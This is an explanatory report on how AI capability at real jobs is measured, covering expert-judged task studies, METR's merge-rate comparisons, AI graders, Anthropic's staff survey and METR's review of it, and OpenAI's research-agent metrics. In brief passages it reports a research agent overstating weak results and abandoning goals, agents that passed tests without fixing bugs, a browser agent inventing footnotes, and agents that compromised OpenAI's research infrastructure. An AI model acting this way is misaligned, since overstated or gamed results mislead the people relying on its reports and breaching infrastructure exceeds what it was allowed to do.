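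They started from O\*NET's task descriptions and used GPT-4 to pick those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. From these they produced 12,078 specific assignments covering 6,648 tasks, and had five of 41 models attempt each one. People with experience of the job first confirmed that an assignment was realistic, then rated each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means better than that.

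Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Readers may have seen different numbers in an earlier version from spring 2026, which used about 17,000 ratings covering just over 3,000 tasks. That version also described a larger collection, then still under way, based on more than 10,000 tasks.

The 60% covers all 41 models, including some old or small ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B, which are listed in the earlier version of the study by Mertens and colleagues. The best models rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025 on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. But the standard may be rather low if such a mixed group of models can pass 60% of the time. The raters judged text on a screen and had to imagine a manager, and nobody used the work and found out later what was wrong with it.

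The study also covered a limited range of tasks, because it left out purely physical ones. Among groups of jobs, the success rate was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and lowest in legal work, at 49.8%. The models wrote a mechanic's reports and instructions, so the 69% doesn't show that they can repair engines.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 60%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually across most text-based work, instead of suddenly becoming able to do one group of tasks after another. They project that if recent progress continues, the best models will produce minimally sufficient work on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. They call this a fast scenario because progress may slow.

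### One brief and no conversation

All three tests give the AI a written assignment and then judge the finished product. But an accountant's client rarely supplies everything at the start. She might send half her receipts, forget to mention that she rented out a room, or change her mind about which expenses to claim. The accountant has to notice what is missing and ask about it.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested one part of this problem by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length. The shorter prompts left out details such as where in the files to find a figure or how to approach the task. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. It still couldn't ask anyone questions, so the experiment didn't test how well it would have handled a conversation.

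Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with a client or working in a team, which rules out tutoring and project management. Brand and Burnham add that the tasks in these tests have no connection to a company's policies or strategy, and that removing confidential information may have made them simpler. They expect professionals to delegate and check more as AI systems reach high scores, but they don't expect those scores to show that AI can take over whole jobs.

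Another problem with GDPval is that about 5% of its tasks assume a date that has already passed, according to Brand and Burnham. One task is to analyze what the energy market will do in the first half of 2025, which is much easier when the AI can look up what happened.

### Handing over a whole research question

A test can remove some of these limits by giving the AI a question to investigate and letting it choose the method, the data and when to stop. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an AI agent each paper's central question but not the paper. The agent couldn't look up the results because they weren't online. The papers' authors had spent months on the same questions and could judge the agent's work in detail.

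The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra money for experiments, and internet access. It did all the engineering without human help. But the authors rejected both papers it wrote, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent proposed approaches much like those of the original authors. It then tested them on small datasets it had invented or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as important findings. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and made no major changes of direction after that. It also finished early, with over half of its model budget unspent, and ignored the limit on the paper's length.

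The researchers had told the agent to get reviews from AI tools as it worked. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running a better experiment. None of GDPval's tasks would have exposed this weakness as clearly, because each comes with a detailed request and the AI never has to decide whether a question is worth pursuing.

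In 2025, one of three papers by an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 met the standard for acceptance in peer review at a conference workshop. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that acceptance is weak evidence, since developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them.

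Two papers are too few to estimate how often AI could do such research, and many human researchers fail to meet the standard. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold led to similar problems, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or its tools.

The original authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. But this can't explain why the AI reviewers, which had no method of their own to defend, didn't recommend accepting any of the drafts.

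## What happens when the same work is scored both ways

Software tests and expert judges usually score different tasks, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in their results comes from the scoring. A few studies avoid this by scoring the same work both ways. In those studies, experts accepted far less of the AI's work than passed the tests.

### Eighteen programming tasks

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an AI system's attempts at 18 tasks from two large public software projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. METR took the tasks from its earlier trial of how AI affects programmers' speed. One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of text without splitting an emoji. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

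METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a basic scaffold, then ran the tests that the human programmers had written for their own solutions. The AI passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and asked whether the project could merge each one, meaning add it to the official code, without substantial extra work. They looked for five kinds of problem:

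| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

None of the 15 attempts was ready to merge, and all had at least three of the five problems. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair an attempt, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time a programmer would have spent on the whole task. Apart from a wrong main function, the problems were about as common in work that passed as in work that failed.

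The score of zero is weaker evidence of poor work than it seems. Only four of the reviewed attempts had passed the tests, and finding none acceptable among four is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, who knew that an AI had written the code. Both projects have very high standards for documentation and testing, so a company that needed a quick internal tool might have been willing to use the same code.

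### Maintainers review 296 changes

METR addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and "main" is the official version of that code.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, and METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI. They worked on GitHub as usual, but without their projects' automatic checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests.

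Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and used those 31 to check this assumption. The maintainers found valid work on only one of the 27 tasks the failed changes covered. OpenAI's audit of the suite suggests that the tests reject correct work more often than that, so METR may have slightly overstated the gap between tests and maintainers.

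After a correction for inconsistent judging, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that pass the tests.

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change didn't solve the reported problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Some changes therefore passed every test without fixing the bug. The mix of reasons varied between models. The maintainers accepted barely more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker at it than the Claude models.

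METR also calculated time horizons from both sets of verdicts:

| Model | 50% horizon, tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough, because most tasks in the suite take people less than an hour, and the maintainers' column apparently leaves out the correction. Still, GPT-5 falls from second place on the tests to joint last in the maintainers' judgement, so a reader with only the test results would have badly misjudged how it compares with the Claude models.

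### The experts also rejected human work

METR's correction comes from a check that more studies should copy. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

corrected score = share of the AI's changes accepted / 0.68

Since 68% of the human changes are accepted, a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50% of the human level. The test scores don't need this adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

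The average gap was 34.9 points without the correction and 24.2 with it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% with the correction.

METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 changes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end. The gap is clearly real, but we don't know its size precisely.

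Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept bad work. If 30% of an AI's changes deserve merging, and maintainers accept 68% of those and 10% of the rest, they accept 27.4% overall. Dividing that by 0.68 gives about 40%, which is ten points too high.

Maintainers sometimes accept bad work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 AI-written changes that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. In timing tests, 18 delivered the promised gain, while nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Automated scoring worked better than maintainers' judgement here because it is hard to tell how fast code runs by reading it.

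The rejections of human work weren't all necessarily mistakes either. One maintainer may reasonably want something that another doesn't, and a project's standards may have risen since it merged the change. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they seem to have objected mostly to minor details. When the decision is yes or no, a small difference of opinion can lead to opposite verdicts. But METR found a similar gap when it counted any change rated above 80% as a success, so objections to minor details can't explain most of the gap.

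If METR had shown the maintainers only AI work, a model exactly as good as the human programmers would have scored 68%, and readers would have concluded that it was much worse than the programmers. Other tests that rely on experts have the same problem. In the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer's work on a project wouldn't always be as good as the first freelancer's, so even a system as good as a typical professional might score well below 100%.

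Hiding the source of the work matters too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, changes that had passed the same automatic checks. For a routine addition of tests, 79.5% were likely to accept a human's change but only 61.5% an AI's. These are survey answers rather than real decisions, but they suggest that reviewers judge work less favourably when they know an AI wrote it. Outside an experiment, acceptance also depends on a contributor's reputation and past dealings with the project, as *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes. METR's method removes most of these influences, although its maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes or guessed from the style that an AI wrote the others.

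### Newer models and a growing gap

If experts' scores rise more slowly than test scores, anyone who extrapolates from test scores will expect useful AI programmers too soon. In METR's data, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) without GPT-5, which was not the leading model on the suite when it came out. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. METR calls the evidence for a slower rise in maintainers' scores weak, which seems right.

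The blog Entropic Thoughts went further, arguing that a flat line fits METR's recent merge rates better than a rising one, and that language models had therefore not improved at programming for over a year. METR's study covers too few models to support such a strong claim. Models that pass more tests have also improved at part of the job, even if maintainers reject as much of their work as before.

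Scores on SWE-bench Verified have since risen a long way. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. This is well above the roughly 84% that OpenAI's audit implied a model could reach without inside knowledge, so memorised answers probably account for some of the rise. METR's study ends with Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show how much of Opus 5's code a maintainer would accept, and we can't work that out from the 97%.

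The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models comes from Senior SWE-Bench, a suite run by the AI company Snorkel. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Opus 5 passed the tests on 62.1% of 95 tasks, but succeeded on only 34.7% when its code also had to be concise and follow the project's practices. About 44% of its passing solutions therefore failed on quality.

The previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, met both standards on 30.5% of tasks, and Ehrenberg's figures imply that it passed the tests on about 44%. Between the two models, the test score rose by about 18 points and the stricter score by only four. This is consistent with a growing gap, but the comparison covers only two models and fewer than 100 tasks. Also, two AI judges assessed quality instead of maintainers. Ehrenberg says that their verdicts match those of expert annotators, but an AI judge that agrees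 with people about one generation of models can be badly wrong about the next.

### An AI judge that stopped agreeing with people

The Remote Labor Index's developers found this out when they tried to replace their human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the AI's work and the professional's in real applications, inspects both, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The developers tuned it on four older models by choosing a single cut-off that made it pass about 3.3% of their work, the same share that people had passed. They then applied it to two newer models:

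| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed GPT-5.5 on 43 of 240 projects (17.9%), while people passed it on only 15, so at least 28 of the judge's passes were wrong.

The tuning probably hid the weakness. If older models' work mostly had obvious faults, a judge could reject nearly all of it even if it couldn't find subtle ones. Newer models' work looks much better, so a judge has to open the files to find what is wrong, as with GPT-5.5's bathroom picture. The Center for AI Safety points out that today's AI systems are worst at operating professional software, so an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the systems it grades.

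The judge's ranking of the models still nearly matched the human one, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. A high correlation was easier to reach because there were only a few models and two of them were well ahead of the others. But a developer who only wanted to know whether a new model beat the old ones would have got the right answer.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval looks better at first. Its agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is one minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement.

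If the AI and the professional were evenly matched and 14% of comparisons were ties, graders who answered at random would agree about 51% of the time. Both results are better than chance, but the experts are far from consensus. The grader predicts one expert's verdict nearly as well as another expert would.

The grader's win rates may still be much less accurate than the experts'. Random disagreements among experts tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but an automated grader's errors may all push a score the same way. The GDPval grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that language models favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts instead, and excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably.

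Human judging also gets harder as AI improves. On GDPval, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators rarely disagreed about whether work passed or failed, because nearly everything failed. But when asked which of two AI systems had come closer to finishing a project, or whether the two were equally close, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, though they rarely gave opposite answers. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement about passes and failures to fall as the work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

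### Why the scores differ

Much of the gap in programming exists because tests leave out part of the work. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They work at Cognition, which makes the AI programmer Devin, and asked maintainers to turn their standards into tests and checklists. In one task, the AI had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The user sees the same warning either way, but if someone later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line will be saved. This code would pass ordinary tests but fails the maintainer's checklist.

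Inconsistent judging explains less. Correcting for it removed about 11 of the 35 points in METR's raw gap, or slightly under a third.

The AI had only one attempt, and it is harder to say how much that lowered the quality of its work. Human programmers normally revise their code after a maintainer comments on it, and the merged changes in METR's comparison had been through that process. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. Someone who tells a model that it forgot the documentation may get a good result a few minutes later. But feedback helps only if the system acts on it, and the research agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. METR suggests measuring how long people and AI systems each take to reach a finished change, including all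 revisions, which would be much closer to what an employer pays for.

In the Remote Labor Index, the AI judge was too lenient because it lacked skill. Lack of skill doesn't explain METR's result well, since the maintainers knew their projects better than almost anyone.

### What each kind of score can support

Test scores can show that a model has improved at the tested part of a job, and large differences between similar models are probably real. They are less reliable for comparing models from different companies, because one company may have put more effort into qualities the tests leave out. For example, GPT-5 fell in METR's study, and Opus 5 clearly led on the tests in Senior SWE-Bench but only tied with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol once quality counted.

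An AI judge can also give a rough ranking, preferably one made by a company that didn't build any of the models being ranked. But it isn't a sound way to estimate what share of work a client would accept unless people have recently checked its scores on work by the same models. The Remote Labor Index shows that a correction based on last year's models is not enough.

To measure an AI system's absolute level, there is no good substitute for experts who judge both its work and human work without knowing who did it. Even then, the result applies only to tasks like the ones in the sample. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks in FrontierCode, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. This implies about 87% on the easiest 50, so the same maintainers' standards could produce a headline score of 13% or 87%, depending on which tasks were used. These figures are already dated because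 Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Experts are less suitable for measuring trends, because their standards can change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the share of AI-written changes that projects merged fell in several categories, and suggested that stricter reviewing may be one reason. A tester could check this by having reviewers judge the same set of old, human-written changes every year. If the acceptance rate for those changes also fell, the reviewers had become stricter.

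An accounting firm could combine the methods fairly cheaply. A program would check the figures in every tax return the AI prepares. A partner would then read 100 of the returns that passed, chosen at random and mixed with returns by the firm's own staff, without knowing who prepared which. That sample would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a system whose work is nearly always acceptable from one whose work needs redoing half the time.

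## Staff surveys and work records inside AI companies

People who use an AI system at work every day see how it handles parts of the job that testers leave out, such as vague requests and changing priorities. Some AI companies now ask their staff whether a model could replace a colleague, and measure how much of the company's work its models already do. Most of this evidence is about AI research and development (R&D), which the companies watch closely because a model that could do it might help build its own successors.

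### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links its safety precautions to what its models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one threshold in the policy was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would have to protect the model against theft and explain in writing how the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

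This is a better working definition than most because it covers a whole job and specifies both the employer and the human standard. The policy also assigns the decision to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. The definition sets no limit on how often the model may fail or how much supervision it may need, though entry-level researchers need supervision too.

Anthropic first tried to use automated tests to determine whether a model could do a researcher's job. A model that can't do most of a set of small research tasks can't do that job, so a low score would show that the model was below that threshold. A high score wouldn't prove that the model could do the job, so the tests were useful only while models scored low.

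Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks in the first set. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. The model made it 190 times as fast with the usual scaffold and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. It also sped up a program that trains a small language model by a factor of 34, against a threshold of four. On a second set of tasks, based partly on the staff's past projects, it scored 0.612 against a threshold of 0.6.

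It fell short on a few tests, including one that was supposed to be easier. On 45 of the longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it solved 21.2 on average, just under the half Anthropic required. OpenAI's audit of that suite suggests correct work may fail some of those tasks.

Anthropic concluded that most of the tests could no longer rule out the threshold, and relied mainly on a survey of its staff.

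### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, but this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. Heavy users know a model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if engineers improved its scaffold and tools. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought a replacement was likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible.

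Anthropic then contacted those five people. Some had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their main one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

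| Answer | At first | As Anthropic reported it | As METR later described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 50% chance within three months | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Likely with improvements | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Never answered directly | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The comments are probably more informative than the count. Several respondents thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job and, with some help, could sometimes finish an entry-level researcher's week-long task in under a day. But they said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large programs. Anthropic also looked at how its staff were using the model and found a significant number of real tasks that it had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

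Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that near-future models could well cross it. It also wrote the risk report that the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had met the threshold, so less depended on the survey than the headline result suggests.

### METR's review

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report to support a broader claim, that Opus 4.6 was not at or very close to the point of fully automating the activities needed for R&D "in key domains". It treated AI research as an early warning for the other domains. Anthropic said that if it became less sure of the claim, it would have to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive, which was also a change from before.

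METR reviewed this argument in spring 2026, using public and confidential evidence. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with the survey, the most serious being that the lowest available answer was "unlikely". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, all would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. A 40% chance of meeting the threshold is too high to support a claim that the risk is very low, even though it isn't a 40% chance of catastrophe. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

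The wording also favoured one answer. Staff read in the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers it reasonable to state a survey's purpose, but thinks the framing may have led staff to understate what the model could do.

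Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the conversations could only move the result toward lower risk. Some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a senior researcher instead of an entry-level one, but Anthropic did not contact them. It could have avoided this problem by asking everyone the same follow-up questions. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, though it notes that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

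One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, but told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report.

METR treats the small sample as a minor issue. Even if all 16 had said no without any follow-up, and Anthropic had picked them at random, as many as 17% of the staff could have disagreed. Asking more people would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if they all had to choose from the same crude options.

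METR also disputes that the conclusion follows from the survey. Anthropic hadn't shown that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on biological weapons. And AI could greatly speed up its own development without completely replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. With only Anthropic's published evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but gives little support to the survey as a method.

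The review wasn't fully independent either. The two organisations had a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants to limit this power to redactions in future. External review isn't yet routine. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but didn't.

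### A trend line and a larger poll

For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes the method, which combines results from many task suites into one score per model. The method estimates the difficulty of each suite and the ability of each model together, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different suites. Anthropic can then plot the scores over time to see whether progress is speeding up.

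This addresses METR's point that AI might accelerate research well before it replaces researchers. But a sudden rise in the score could come from AI doing more of the research or simply from more computing power, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The score is also very weak evidence of whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and that the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview. In the earlier Opus 4.6 survey, the median estimate was twice as much, with individual answers ranging from a 30% gain to a 700% gain. The rise may reflect a better model, but the two surveys covered different people, and there is good reason to doubt that workers can estimate such gains accurately.

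### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best evidence on that comes from METR's trial of programmers in the first half of 2025. METR recruited experienced developers of public software projects and randomly decided which of their tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took about 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). But the developers believed AI had sped them up, according to the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

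These were skilled people judging their own work on projects they knew well, and they were wrong about the direction of the effect. One likely reason is that a developer who finishes a task with AI in two hours never finds out how long it would have taken without AI.

Anthropic's respondents had a harder question in some ways, because they had to imagine what the model could do after three months of future improvements. METR is especially sceptical of such guesses from people who haven't used a model much. But the trial doesn't show that Anthropic's respondents were wrong, since judging whether a model can do a job is different from estimating how much time it saves. The error in the trial also made AI look more useful than it was, while METR's main worry about the wording of Anthropic's survey was that it made AI look less capable, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel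 out.

The 2025 result is now out of date, and METR has struggled to replace it. METR (2026) started a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

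The true gains were probably larger, because developers also withheld some tasks from the study when they expected AI to help with them. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves two of the ten hours, or 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks to avoid possibly having to do them by hand, the trial will measure no saving.

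METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once. If three tasks each take two hours but overlap completely, the developer spends two hours, not six, so timing each task separately hides most of the gain.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR describing its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much more. METR is considering other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave. Researchers therefore lost their best check on self-reports just as companies began to rely more on those reports.

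### One writer's three tasks

Someone can also give AI a few pieces of their own work and see whether they would use the results. A writer at Epoch AI did this in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), using three tasks that he or his colleagues had already completed. He chose tasks he thought would be fairly difficult for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, roughly the effort he would make in a normal working week.

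The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's, and some features were missing.

The second was to write an article about a survey of AI forecasters. The writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data and then about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback. This fixed some problems, but so many small errors remained that he would rather have started again.

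The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

The writer then forecast when AI would do each task well enough for him to use the result:

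| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Date by which he gives a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

His judgement has an advantage over the developers' estimates because he examined finished work instead of imagining how long it would have taken him. It is also more specific than Anthropic's survey, in which a respondent who ticks "unlikely" doesn't say what the model would get wrong. Anyone can repeat his three tasks with a newer model and see which faults remain. Whether his forecasts come true will also show how good his judgement was.

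This evidence is limited because one person chose the tasks, ran them and judged the results. A more determined user might have got the same models to do much more. AI companies have also released several stronger models since, so the failures are weak evidence about what AI can do today.

Even if AI eventually does all three tasks, the writer expects to move on to whatever AI still does badly rather than lose his job at that point. If AI became better than people at preparing podcast questions, for example, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Epoch AI would like people in many other occupations to run similar trials, which would show whether jobs generally shift in this way.

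### OpenAI's research intern

Company records can cover far more work than a survey or a personal trial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public task suites can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In autumn 2025, it had set a goal of building one by September 2026.

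The definition covers less than the name suggests, because a human intern also learns over the months, notices problems that nobody mentioned, and sometimes turns a vague request into a well-defined one. OpenAI also doesn't give a success rate that the system has to reach, so an outsider couldn't use the definition to show that the company had missed its goal.

One figure OpenAI published is how long its agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of running time per person per day, assuming an eight-hour workday. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the humans worked.

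The figure shows how heavily researchers use agents, not that agents do three-quarters of the research. An agent that spends an hour repeating the same mistake adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug, and a researcher can start four agents on the same problem and throw away three of the results. Researchers presumably wouldn't use agents so much if the work were worthless, but the figure could double without the agents becoming any more able.

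Activity can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. In July, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training models. The computing power used for one kind of training dropped sharply, although the models were as capable as before.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the output. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. Deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for it, so planning would be a small share of the output even if the agents did a lot of it.

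Records of how often staff ask each other for help are perhaps more convincing. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests to other teams for technical help in a main internal channel, and one team has stopped holding its in-person help sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the requests. The decline suggests that agents now give some of the help that colleagues used to give, though better infrastructure might explain part of it.

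The most direct evidence of ability is the success rate. OpenAI has an AI classifier read the records of agents' work, estimate how long a person would have needed, and decide whether the agent succeeded. The success rate excludes tasks whose outcome is unclear, which probably removes many of the messier ones. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 40% of tasks of that length, for example, they would complete fewer than 20% without help.

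A system that needs help could still do an intern's job, since few interns get through a day's work without asking a question. But answering a quick question and taking over a failed task both count as interventions, even though the second is much stronger evidence that the system couldn't replace someone. Recording how many minutes people spent helping would distinguish them.

### The share of research that Claude leads

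Eleven days later, Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, based on Epoch AI's proposed 0-to-5 scale for how far AI has taken over a task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated on over 90% of the work, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

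To calculate the index, Anthropic collected evidence from Slack, the messaging service its staff use, and other work records. It then used its own models to rate how much of each kind of work Claude was doing.

The index is closer to what an employer wants to know than agent-workdays are, because it measures who does the work rather than how long the software runs. An entry-level researcher also works from general requests under supervision, so a rise in the share that Claude leads is relevant to Anthropic's old threshold. But the index covers the whole company's research, so Claude could lead 26% of it by doing simple tasks that used to be spread across everyone's week, without being able to do any one person's job.

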